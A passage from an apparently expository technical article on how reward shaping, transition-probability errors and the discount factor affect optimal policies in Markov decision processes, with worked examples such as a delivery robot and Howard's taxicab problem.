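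Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The sum telescopes because the agent gains each intermediate state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, with the same discount weight both times. As T grows, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, provided that the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value in a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and so does every action value. The action gaps don't change, and a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of the optimum.

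Take the robot's optimal values as potentials: 6.48 at the fork, 7.2 on the road, 8 at the doorstep and 0 at both ends.

| State and action | Expected reward | Expected shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, near | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 6.48 = −6.48 | −2.48 |
| Fork, far | 0 | 0.9 × 7.2 − 6.48 = 0 | 0 |
| Road, continue | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 7.2 = 0 | 0 |
| Doorstep, continue | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 |

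The long-term disadvantage of going near, 2.48, is now an immediate penalty, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. Klassen notes that this choice of potential makes the optimal value zero in every state and makes learning easy. Designers would have to solve the problem first to know this potential, so in practice they use a rough guess at the optimal values.

The shaped rewards are very different from the originals, but both lead the robot to make the same choices at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the choices differ. Under the original rewards, going far is worth only 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the robot should go near. Under the shaped rewards, going far is still worth 0 and going near −2.48, so it should go far. This happens because the shaping term contains a fixed γ, here 0.9. With any other discount factor, the amount added on arrival no longer cancels the amount subtracted on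 departure.

Shaping also needs care where a task ends. If the agent stops collecting rewards after N steps, the leftover γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the total, and it depends on where the agent stopped. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 and the other 100. With potentials of 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worthless one looks better for any γ above about 0.1. The remedy is to set the potential of every end state to zero. (Continuing to apply the shaping term after the end would work too, because an agent that sits in an end state forever pays its potential back in instalments.)

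Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any added reward other than potential shaping can produce a suboptimal policy in some MDP. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this only means other forms are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for all transition probabilities. In a particular MDP, many other changes do preserve it. For example, cutting the near reward from 4 to 3 is not potential shaping, but the robot still goes far.

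The remaining change that leaves the optimal policy unchanged applies to rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate show that one can redistribute reward among the possible next states of an action as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. The robot at the doorstep earns 10 for a delivery and 0 for a failure, which averages 8 at a success rate of 0.8. A reward of 12.5 for a delivery and −10 for a failure also averages 8. The same policy is therefore optimal for an owner with the first rewards, who is indifferent to failed deliveries, and an owner with the second, who hates them.

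Whether the two reward schemes give the same optimal policy depends on the success rate. If it drops to 0.6, the average reward for going far is 6 under the first scheme, or 4.86 after discounting, which is still better than going near. Under the second scheme the average is 3.5, or 2.84 after discounting, so going near is better. Redistributing rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only for one set of transition probabilities, just as shaping is guaranteed to preserve it only for one γ.

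Skalse and Abate prove that, for given transition probabilities and γ, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Other changes to the rewards can alter the ranking but keep the same optimal policies. For example, if an agent has three options worth 5, 4 and 1, swapping the values of the last two changes the ranking, but the first option is still the best. The general method for keeping the optimal policies is to choose any new optimal value for each state, then set the rewards so that the previously optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less.

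### Adding a constant

In a process that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because this is a case of potential shaping with Φ = −k/(1−γ) in every state.

A task that ends is different if the constant stops when the task does. Suppose the robot pays a running cost k for each step until it finishes. Going near takes one step and costs k. Going far takes three and costs (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)k = 2.71k after discounting. The robot should go far only if

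6.48 − 2.71k ≥ 4 − k,

which fails once k exceeds 2.48/1.71, or about 1.45. If the robot had to go on paying k in the end states forever, both routes would cost 10k and no running cost could change its choice.

A running cost and another difference can also change the optimal policy together when neither would alone. The robot still goes far with only a far reward of 8 or only a running cost of 0.8. With both, going far is worth 3.02 and going near is worth 3.20, so the robot goes near.

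In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe giving a robot in a maze a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes, to encourage it to leave as quickly as possible. Adding 1 to each of those rewards would make them all 0, so the robot would have no reason to look for the exit. Adding 2 would make each reward +1, so the optimal policy would be to stay in the maze forever.

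## Differences in transition probabilities

Going far is worth 8.1 times the probability that the delivery succeeds. If that probability falls below 0.494, going far is worth less than the near reward of 4, so the robot should go near. This is a fall of 38% from 0.8. The far reward could fall by the same percentage before the robot should switch, because the value of going far depends only on the product of the probability and the reward. In tasks with loops, changes in transition probabilities and changes in rewards have quite different effects.

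### How one changed probability spreads

In the formula V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π, the inverse matrix contains the expected discounted number of visits to each state and multiplies the rewards. The inverse depends on the transition probabilities, so changing one of them can change the expected visits to every state the agent may reach afterwards.

Suppose a failed delivery sends the robot back to the fork to try again. A robot that always goes far then makes 1.17 discounted visits to the fork if deliveries succeed with probability 0.8, and 1.57 if they succeed with probability 0.5. Its visits to the road and the doorstep rise by the same 34%. With success probability p, this policy is worth

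8.1p / (0.271 + 0.729p).

At p = 0.8 the second chances raise the value from 6.48 to 7.59, and far stays optimal until p falls below 0.209. The value no longer changes at a constant rate. A one-percentage-point drop in p lowers the value by about 0.03 near p = 0.8 but by about 0.13 near p = 0.2.

A fixed policy's value always has this form, one linear function divided by another, when a single row of P changes. A row holds the probabilities of all next states after one action a in one state s. Let the new probabilities be P(s′ | s, a) + θd(s′), where the numbers d(s′) add up to zero and θ is the size of the change. Let N(x, s) be the discounted number of visits to s, before the change, by an agent that starts in x and follows a policy that takes action a in s. The new matrix differs from the old one by a column multiplied by a row, and the rank-one update formula (also known as the Sherman–Morrison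 formula) gives the inverse of such a matrix. The new value is

V_θ(x) = V(x) + θ N(x, s) D / (1 − γθK),

with D = Σ d(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] and K = Σ d(s′) N(s′, s).

D compares the outcomes that gain probability with those that lose it, counting both the reward for the transition and the discounted value of the next state. K measures how much more often the agent returns to s as a result. In the retry task, a robot that fails misses a reward of 10 but returns to a fork with a value of 7.59, so D = −10 + 0.9 × 7.59 = −3.17.

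The slope of V_θ(x) in θ is N(x, s)D/(1 − γθK)². Here 1 − γθK is the old number of visits to s, starting from s, divided by the new number. Both numbers are positive, so the slope has the same sign as D for every θ, and the policy's value moves in only one direction as θ grows. The value of a policy that avoids action a in state s doesn't depend on θ, so the ranking of the two policies can change at most once.

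This simple behaviour may not hold when two rows change. Suppose that in the original task, without retries, the road may also be closed. One person thinks the road is certainly open and the handover at the door succeeds with probability 0.45. Another thinks the road is open with probability 0.45 and the handover is certain to succeed. Both value the far route at 8.1 × 0.45 = 3.65 and would go near. If they average their estimates, both probabilities become 0.725, the far route is worth 8.1 × 0.725² = 4.26, and the robot should go far. Averaging the transition probabilities of people who agree on the optimal policy may therefore give a policy that none of them would choose, whereas averaging their rewards keeps the agreed policy optimal.

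### Which errors matter

If D is zero, the change has no effect on the policy's value, however large θ is. An error in one row of the transition matrix affects the policy's value only if it shifts probability between outcomes with different values.

Errors in many rows at once also leave the set of optimal policies unchanged if they preserve the average of r + γV for every state and action, where V is the true optimal value. V then still solves the Bellman equation, so every action value stays the same. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* bounds the loss from errors that do shift this average. If the agent measures the shift with the true model's V, the bound is the shift times 2γ/(1−γ)², or 19,800 at γ = 0.99. If it uses the V of its own wrong model, the factor is 2γ/(1−γ), or 198.

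An irreversible bad outcome makes D large, and a long-lived agent may face the risk many times. A machine that earns 1 at each step forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. If each step also carries a 0.1% chance of permanent breakdown, its value drops to 91. Suppose instead that the owner's model omits a minor delay that occurs on half of all steps and reduces earnings by 0.1 each time. This error in probability is 500 times as large as omitting the breakdown risk, but the machine is still worth about 95. An owner who could rent the machine out for a safe 0.94 per step, worth 94 in total, should do so if it has the breakdown risk, but not if it has only the delays.

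Planners often leave rare events out of their models for lack of data. In *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) study this problem because it is important in transport planning. They replace the transition law P with (1−ε)P + εQ, where Q contains the rare event, and calculate how fast the optimal value changes as ε rises from zero. If the rate is high, it may be worth collecting data on the event.

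They calculate this rate both for a planner who finds a new optimal policy after the change and for one who keeps the old policy. In a finite MDP with a single best action in every state, the two rates are equal, because the old policy stays optimal for small enough ε. The rate therefore doesn't show whether a policy switch is nearby. It can also be inaccurate for larger ε. For the machine, it predicts a loss of 9.9 at a breakdown risk of 0.1%, close to the true 9.0, but 99 at a risk of 1%, where the true loss is 49.8.

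*Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2025) also notes that a small disturbance at one stage can accumulate over later ones, particularly in long-term problems. How fast this happens depends on how long the agent takes to get from one state to another, and Ortner bounds estimation errors in terms of these travel times. A lemma in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) compares the longest expected time to reach a destination in two models that allow the same transitions. The two times differ by at most half their product multiplied by d, the difference in transition probabilities. For example, if the chance of arriving at each step is 0.5% rather than 1%, the expected journey takes 200 steps rather than 100. The chances of arriving and of not arriving each change by 0.005, so d is 0.01.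 The bound is then ½ × 200 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 steps, which equals the actual difference.

### Errors in places the agent never goes

If an agent never visits s, then N(x, s) = 0, so an error about s doesn't affect the value of its current policy. But the error can still keep the agent from finding a better policy that visits s.

Suppose the robot believes that far deliveries succeed with probability 0.4, when the true figure is 0.8. It values the far route at 3.24, so it takes the near one. It earns 4 on every trip, as its model predicts, but this is 2.48 less than going far would earn on average. Nothing it observes contradicts its model, because it never reaches the doorstep.

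The opposite error is easier to correct because acting on it tends to produce evidence against it. A robot that believes its success probability is 0.8 when it is actually 0.4 goes far and sees more than half of its deliveries fail. An agent that is too pessimistic about an action it hasn't tried can remain so indefinitely unless it deliberately explores.

### Better odds and the best action

When many rows of the transition matrix change at once, some changes can raise the value while others lower it. Müller (1997), in *How Does the Value Function of a Markov Decision Process Depend*, shows that the optimal value is monotone in the transition law under suitable stochastic orders, which are ways of ranking probability distributions. He applies this to inventory control and optimal stopping.

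The best-known order is first-order stochastic dominance. If the states are ranked from worst to best, one distribution over next states dominates another when, for every rank, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that rank or better.

Suppose all states in model 1 offer the same actions, and that for each action a better state gives at least as high a reward and a dominating distribution over next states. Then the optimal value V₁ never falls as the state improves. Suppose also that model 2 has the same rewards and γ, but each of its distributions dominates its counterpart in model 1. Starting from V₁, one round of value iteration in model 2 gives a value of at least V₁ in every state. Further rounds never lower these values and converge to V₂, so V₂ ≥ V₁ in every state.

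The conclusion can fail if the ranking of states doesn't match their values. A shop might rank its states by stock, with a full warehouse as the best, but if storage is expensive, making a full warehouse more likely can lower the shop's value. There are also many pairs of distributions in which neither dominates the other. With three states, for instance, this is true of a distribution that always gives the middle state and one that gives the best and worst states with equal probability.

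Even when a change in transition probabilities must raise the optimal value, the best action can change in either direction. For example, suppose an agent at level 0 can either do nothing or climb one level for a reward of −4. On the next step, it receives a reward of 10 if it is at level 1 or above, and the task ends. At γ = 0.9, climbing is worth 9 − 4 = 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the transition probabilities change so that the agent always rises one level in addition to any climb, doing nothing is worth 9 and climbing is still worth 5. The optimal value rises from 5 to 9, and the best action changes from climbing to doing nothing.

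*Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (Light, 2019) gives conditions under which better odds raise the optimal action in every state. In one example, the next state is the current state plus the action plus random noise. The reward rises with the state at an increasing rate and falls as the action rises. If the noise distribution improves in the sense of dominance, the optimal action never falls, because each unit of effort then raises the state from a higher level, where the gain in reward is larger. The increasing rate is crucial. The climbing agent's reward levels off at 10, so luck replaces effort instead of making it more productive.

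The optimal policy can depend on the spread of outcomes as well as their level. Light describes savers whose income becomes more variable but stays the same on average. They should save more if their preferences meet certain conditions, one of which is that the benefit of extra consumption falls more and more slowly as consumption grows.

### The loss from estimated probabilities

Mastin and Jaillet (2012), in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that computes its policy from estimated probabilities, stores it in a table and then follows the table in the real world. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and the agent knows them exactly. Let k be the largest total variation error in any row, which is half of d. They prove that

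loss ≤ 2Rγk / [(1−γ)(1 − γ(1−k))].

With R = 1, this is twice the bound that Lobel and Parr later proved for the value of a single policy with correct rewards. Mastin and Jaillet construct an example in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to their bound. Their example has a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but the same design works with discounting if k is small enough.

In this example, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and k = 0.05. The agent chooses between two paths and, at each step, stays on its chosen path with probability 0.95. Otherwise, path A leads to an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and path B leads to an absorbing state that gives no reward. The estimated model swaps these two destinations. Path A also gives a reward of 0.53 for each step on which the agent stays on it.

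| Path | True value | Value in the estimated model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.21 (wages and jackpot) | 3.10 (wages only) |
| B | 0 | 3.10 (jackpot only) |

Any extra reward on path B, however small, makes the agent choose it and lose about 6.21, when no policy could earn more than 10. Because of errors of five percentage points, the agent expects a jackpot on path B that doesn't exist and overlooks the real one on the other path, so the loss can be twice the error in either path's value.

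Mastin and Jaillet stress that they consider only the worst case, and that such extreme examples are unlikely in practice. Their bound for a task of T steps without discounting is kRT(T+1), so doubling the length of a long task roughly quadruples the bound. An agent with poor estimates can sometimes do better by planning fewer steps ahead.

They also suggest that problems with special structure may allow smaller bounds. For example, *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (2025) derives explicit policies that minimise the long-run average cost of "totally separable" MDPs. When a disturbance of size ε changes the separable structure, these policies fall short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to ε.

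### How close is close enough?

In a finite MDP, an agent whose estimated probabilities all approach the true ones will eventually lose almost nothing. With continuous states, such as positions, the answer depends on what "approach" means. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, compare three meanings:

- **Total variation:** the largest error in the probability of any event shrinks to zero.
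- **Setwise:** the error for each event shrinks to zero, but not necessarily at the same rate for all events.
- **Weak:** the average of every bounded continuous function approaches its true value. A prediction that is off by a shrinking distance passes this test, although it may fail the other two.

Total variation gives the strongest guarantee. If costs are bounded and the error goes to zero uniformly over all states and actions, the loss also goes to zero, at the rate in the general transition bound. But this condition is hard to meet with a model learned from data. The empirical distribution of a finite sample puts all its probability on the observed points, so its total variation distance from a smooth distribution doesn't shrink as the sample grows, even though it converges weakly to that distribution.

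Weakly close transition probabilities do not guarantee close optimal costs, as one of Kara and Yüksel's counterexamples shows. At each step, an agent places a marker at −1 or 1, and its cost is the squared distance between the marker and its position. In the true model, its position jumps at random between −1 and 1, so it can always match the marker to its position, and the optimal cost is 0. In the nth approximate model, each jump from −1 or 1 lands 1/n short of −1 or 1, and from any other position the agent moves to 0 and stays there, at a cost of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the optimal cost in the approximate models approaches 8.1 as n grows. It does not approach 0 because the true transition law changes abruptly at −1 and 1.

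Kara and Yüksel rule out such cases by requiring bounded, continuous costs, a compact set of actions (for numbers, a bounded set that includes its end points) and transition laws that vary continuously with the state and action. The approximate laws must also converge to the true ones even when the state and action shift slightly along the way. The optimal cost under the approximate laws then converges to the true optimal cost, but the policy can still be terrible.

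In their example, every action in the true model leads to position 1. In the approximate model, an agent that starts at 0 can stay just below 1 forever at no cost. Because it never reaches 1, a policy that takes a pointless action there, at a cost of 3, is still optimal from 0. In the true model, the agent following this policy moves to 1 immediately and incurs a cost of 3 at every step from then on, however close the two models are.

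Kara and Yüksel prove that, under the continuity conditions, the loss goes to zero if the policy is also required to be optimal from every starting state, including those the agent doesn't expect to visit. An agent that sees its state only through a noisy sensor doesn't need this extra requirement if the distribution of sensor readings changes smoothly enough with the state, because the agent can't choose a bad action at only one exact position.

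*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* also gives a rate for problems in which the optimal value changes smoothly with the state. Suppose the optimal value in the agent's model changes by at most 5 per metre, and the model's predictions of where a robot arm will stop are off by a millimetre. At γ = 0.9, the loss is then at most 18 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.09.

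### Policies that survive a range of probabilities

Sometimes an agent knows only a range for each probability, so a bounded-parameter MDP gives an interval for every transition probability and reward. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey the broader class of robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. In *Bounding the difference between the values of robust and non robust Markov decision problems* (2024), for example, the set contains every probability distribution within a certain distance of the agent's best estimate.

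If the success rate of far deliveries is between 0.55 and 0.9, going far is optimal throughout the range. If it is between 0.4 and 0.9, neither going near nor going far is optimal throughout. The usual robust solution is the policy with the highest worst-case value. For the wider range, this is going near, which guarantees 4, while going far guarantees only 3.24. But if the true rate is 0.9, the value of going near is 3.29 below optimal, whereas the value of going far is never more than 0.76 below optimal. The policy with the best worst case can therefore be well below optimal over most of the range.

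The one-row formula makes the worst case for a fixed policy easier to find. The policy's value moves in one direction as a row changes along a straight line, so if each row can vary independently, the worst case lies at a corner of the allowed region. If each probability is limited to an interval, the worst case gives as much probability as possible to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Starting with the best outcome instead gives the best case.

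If a policy's worst case is at least as good as every rival's best case, it is optimal throughout the range of possible transition probabilities. Many policies that fail this test are also optimal throughout the range. Suppose two routes lead to the same door in the same number of steps, and one gives a bonus reward of 0.1 on the way. The route with the bonus is better whatever the success rate at the door, but if that rate is uncertain, its worst case is well below the other route's best case. It fails the test because the test compares the routes at different success rates, even though both routes use the same door and so have the same rate.

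## Optimal policies across the full range of discount factors

At the fork, going near is worth 4 whatever the discount factor, because the reward arrives at once. Going far is worth 8γ², because an expected reward of 8 arrives two steps later. The two values are equal when γ² = 0.5, or γ ≈ 0.707. The robot should go near if its discount factor is below this threshold and far if it is above.

The size of a difference in γ is therefore a poor predictor of whether the optimal policy changes. Agents with discount factors of 0.70 and 0.71 choose differently, while agents with 0.75 and 0.99 both go far, even though their effective horizons are 4 and 100 steps.

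Every finite MDP has a similar structure, though the optimal policy may switch more times. The range of discount factors [0, 1) splits into finitely many intervals, each with a single policy that is optimal throughout.

### Why there are finitely many intervals

The proof, which Grand-Clément and Petrik set out in steps, begins with the value of one policy π in an MDP with n states. The values solve the linear system (I − γP^π)V = r^π. Cramer's rule expresses the solution for each state as a ratio of two determinants:

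V^π(s) = det(Aₛ) / det(A), with A = I − γP^π.

Here Aₛ is the matrix A with r^π in place of the column for state s. A determinant is a sum of products, each with one entry from every column, and every entry of A is at most linear in γ. So det(A) is a polynomial in γ of degree at most n. The column r^π doesn't contain γ, so det(Aₛ) has degree at most n − 1. The denominator, det(A), is never zero for γ below 1 because A has an inverse there.

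For the robot that goes far, the value simplifies to 8γ². When the task allows retries, the loop adds a denominator, so the value of always going far is 8γ²/(1 − 0.2γ³).

Now take two policies and one state, and write the policies' values there as N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂. The values are equal exactly when

N₁D₂ − N₂D₁ = 0.

The left-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 2n − 1, so unless it is zero everywhere, it has at most 2n − 1 roots. Two policies therefore have equal values in that state either at every γ or at only finitely many. In the task with retries, going near and going far have equal value when 8γ² = 4(1 − 0.2γ³), which has one solution between 0 and 1, at about 0.684. The retries make going far worthwhile at a slightly lower discount factor than before.

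With n states and k actions in each, there are kⁿ deterministic policies. In any given state, the values of two of these policies are either equal at every γ in [0, 1) or equal at only finitely many. Taken over all states and pairs of policies, the points of the second kind divide [0, 1) into finitely many intervals. Inside an interval, no difference in value can change sign, because values vary continuously with γ and the difference would have to pass through zero. A deterministic policy that is optimal at one γ inside an interval is therefore at least as good as every other policy in every state throughout that interval. By continuity, it is also optimal at the dividing points on either side.

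The optimal policy stays the same at many marks, because two suboptimal policies can swap rank without affecting the best one. Merging neighbouring intervals that share an optimal policy gives the partition of [0, 1).

The partition can also show whether two discount factors lead to the same optimal choice when the general error bounds cannot. For example, the observer with γ = 0.85 and the robot with γ = 0.9 agree about the fork because both discount factors lie above 0.707.

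### Policies that are optimal near 1

The last interval runs up to 1, so a policy that is optimal throughout it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. This proves that every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) studied agents that do not discount and treated γ = 1 as the limiting case of smaller discount factors.

Without discounting, total reward can be infinite, so a common approach is to maximise the average reward per step. As Grand-Clément and Petrik note, a Blackwell optimal policy always achieves the highest possible average, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell optimal. In the fork, for example, the robot earns nothing after its delivery, so going near and going far both have a long-run average of 0, but only going far is Blackwell optimal.

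Veinott defined a series of criteria between these two, and *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) extends them to two-player games. For d = −1, 0, 1, …, a policy is d-sensitive optimal if its value minus any rival's, multiplied by (1−γ)^(−d), has a limit that is not negative as γ approaches 1. At d = −1 this is the same as average optimality. The near policy's value minus the far policy's is 4 − 8γ², which tends to −4. Multiplying this by 1−γ gives 0 in the limit, so near passes at d = −1, but at d = 0 the factor is 1, so the limit is still −4 and near fails.

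A policy that passes at every level d is Blackwell optimal. Allamigeon and colleagues show that checking a limited number of levels is enough. If the rewards are integers with absolute value at most W, the number of levels needed grows at most in proportion to √(n(1 + log W)).

The existence proof relies on a finite list of candidate policies and on values that are ratios of polynomials, and both conditions can fail in other kinds of problem. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent that maximises (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where S is its total discounted reward and θ sets its attitude to risk. Discounting makes later gambles smaller, so the agent's choices become closer to risk-neutral over time. Its best action in a given state can therefore depend on the step number, and there are infinitely many policies of that kind. Pitera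 and Stettner still prove a weaker result for problems in which every transition has a positive probability. For any fixed step, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted agent uses at that step gives the best long-run risk-adjusted average when applied forever.

Robust MDPs can violate the other condition. If the set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action has finitely many corners, the worst case is at one of them, and Grand-Clément and Petrik's argument still holds. With more general sets, the worst-case value need not be a ratio of polynomials on any interval of discount factors ending at 1. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a robust MDP in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither action stays optimal and no Blackwell optimal policy exists.

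### Finding every switch

In *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966), Smallwood worked out how to find the intervals, because decision makers often don't know their discount factor precisely. The procedure finds the γ at which two policies are equally good, then uses such points to map the optimal policies over a chosen range. The range has to stop short of 1, so the procedure cannot confirm that a policy is Blackwell optimal.

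Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, removed this limit with linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The variables x(s, a) are the discounted numbers of times that the agent takes action a in state s, starting once from every state. The programme maximises Σ r(s, a)x(s, a) subject to

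Σₐ x(j, a) − γ Σ P(j | s, a) x(s, a) = 1 for every state j,

with no x(s, a) below zero. The second sum runs over all states and actions, and the constraint makes the visits to j equal to the one start there plus the discounted arrivals. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a corner of the region that these constraints allow, with one positive variable per state.

The simplex method moves from corner to corner by changing one action at a time, guided by reduced costs. For a policy π, the reduced cost of action a in state s is

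V^π(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′),

which is what the agent loses by taking a once and then returning to π. Checking single changes of action is enough, so the policy is optimal if no reduced cost is negative. For an optimal policy with no ties, the smallest reduced cost among the alternatives in a state is the action gap there.

An ordinary simplex calculation uses numbers and solves the problem for one γ. Hordijk and colleagues use ratios of polynomials instead, so a single table covers a range of discount factors. Their procedure has four steps:

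1. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so start with the action that has the highest immediate reward in each state.
2. Write every reduced cost as a function of γ.
3. Raise γ until a reduced cost reaches zero and is about to become negative. This is a switch.
4. Bring in the action with that reduced cost, recalculate and continue from step 3. Stop when no reduced cost becomes negative before γ reaches 1.

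The final policy is Blackwell optimal. To locate the zeros, Hordijk and colleagues use Sturm's theorem, which counts a polynomial's real roots in any interval. They halve the interval repeatedly until they isolate the nearest root. An analyst could instead solve the MDP at many sample values of γ, but this can miss a narrow interval between two samples.

Someone who wants only the Blackwell optimal policy can skip the switches. Hordijk and colleagues work with the interest rate ρ = 1/γ − 1, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. For very small ρ, the sign of a polynomial is the sign of its lowest-order nonzero coefficient. At the fork, far beats near when 8/(1+ρ)² − 4 is positive, which is the same as

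4 − 8ρ − 4ρ² > 0.

The constant term is 4, so the policy *far* is better for every ρ close enough to 0. The simplex method goes straight to the last interval by comparing policies on this coefficient alone.

The algebra grows quickly with the size of the problem. Hordijk and colleagues estimated that a car-replacement problem from Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* would need a table of 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. They thought a mainframe could probably handle it but preferred methods that use the problem's structure. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation.

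### Howard's taxicab problem

Hordijk and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a smaller example from the same book. A taxi driver works in three towns, A, B and C. After each trip the driver can cruise the streets for the next passenger or wait at the nearest taxi stand. The choice affects where the next passenger is likely to go and how much the trip pays. In Howard's description, which the University of Texas reproduces, the rewards are net of expenses such as the cost of cruising.

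| Town | Action | Chance of going to A | Chance of going to B | Chance of going to C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cruise | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 8 |
| A | stand | 1/16 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 2.75 |
| B | cruise | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 16 |
| B | stand | 1/16 | 7/8 | 1/16 | 15 |
| C | cruise | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7 |
| C | stand | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 4 |

Trips from B pay best, and waiting at a stand makes the next trip much more likely to end in B. But waiting pays less immediately than cruising, by 1 in B, 3 in C and 5.25 in A, so a driver who cares only about the next fare should cruise everywhere.

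The first switch is easy to find by hand. Let x = V(B) − V(A) and y = V(B) − V(C) be the advantages of being in B when the driver cruises everywhere. Subtracting the equations for the towns' values gives

x = 8 − γy/4 and y = 9 − γx/4.

Adding these gives x + y = 17/(1 + γ/4). In B, the reduced cost of the stand is the immediate loss of 1 minus the discounted gain from being in B more often:

1 − (7γ/16)(x + y).

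Setting this to zero and substituting for x + y gives 1 + γ/4 = 119γ/16, so γ = 16/115, or about 0.139. At this discount factor, the reduced costs of the stand are still 4.71 in A and 2.41 in C, so only the action in B changes.

The same calculation for the new policy shows that the stand in C becomes optimal next. Its reduced cost reaches zero when 95γ² − 416γ + 192 = 0, at γ ≈ 0.524. The stand in A follows when 91γ² + 1632γ − 1344 = 0, at γ ≈ 0.789. These values match the rounded figures that Hordijk and colleagues obtained.

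| Discount factor | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | cruise | cruise | cruise |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | cruise | stand | cruise |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | cruise | stand | stand |
| 0.79 to 1 | stand | stand | stand |

The optimal action changes in one town at a time, in order of how much the driver gives up by waiting there. Drivers with discount factors of 0.55 and 0.75 follow the same policy, but drivers with 0.78 and 0.80 choose different actions in town A.

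That last disagreement makes little difference to earnings. Starting in A with γ = 0.80, a driver who always uses the stands earns 55.08 in total. Following the policy of the driver with γ = 0.78 instead reduces this by 0.16, or about 0.3%. As with a change in rewards, the loss is zero at the point where the optimal policy switches and grows gradually beyond it.

Howard's original problem has a third action, waiting for a radio call, which is available in A and C. Hordijk and colleagues leave it out. Its reduced cost is positive throughout all four intervals, so adding it back would not change the table. Bricker (2001), in *MDP*, solves the problem with all three actions at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.833. The stand is best in every town, in agreement with the table. The action gaps are 8.44 in B and 2.27 in C but only 0.33 in A, where the best action changes at a nearby discount factor.

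Bricker also finds that using the stands everywhere gives the highest average reward, $13.34 per trip, as a Blackwell optimal policy must. But trips vary in length. When Bricker includes waiting and driving times, the driver earns slightly more per minute by cruising in A, 35.94 cents instead of 35.83. An MDP with one discount factor per step discounts short and long trips equally, so the choice of what counts as a step can also affect which policy is optimal.

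### How many switches are possible?

For fixed rewards and transition probabilities, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an upper bound on the number of different sets of optimal policies that can occur as γ varies. The bound is the number of pairs of distinct visit distributions that policies can produce from each starting state, summed over all starting states and multiplied by 2n + 1. The factor 2n + 1 comes from Lippman's *On the set of optimal policies in discrete dynamic programming* (1968) and limits how many times two visit distributions can switch which one has the higher value as γ varies.

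Counting polynomial degrees gives a smaller factor. The polynomial N₁D₂ − N₂D₁ has at most 2n − 1 roots. One is always at γ = 1, where both denominators are zero because every row of I − P sums to zero, so at most 2n − 2 roots are below 1. If rewards depend only on the current state, all policies also have equal values at γ = 0, so another root is there.

Allamigeon and colleagues obtain a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. The set of optimal policies can change only where such a comparison changes sign. Each comparison depends on a reduced cost, which contains the values of just one policy and so has only one denominator. Removing the root at γ = 1 leaves a polynomial in the interest rate of degree at most n − 1. Allamigeon and colleagues also construct MDPs in which the last switch is a root of a polynomial of degree n − 1 with integer coefficients,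 but not of any such polynomial of lower degree.

The taxi problem has three towns and eight policies. Each town has 28 pairs of visit distributions, or 84 in total, so the older limit on switches in the optimal policy is 7 × 84 = 588. Only 12 pairs of policies differ in a single town, and the better policy in each pair can change at most twice, which gives a limit of 24. The optimal policy actually switches three times.

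None of these limits prevents a policy from becoming optimal again after another replaces it. Two policies can alternate as γ rises, so two agents may have the same optimal policy even if several switches occur between their discount factors.

### Which problems have switches

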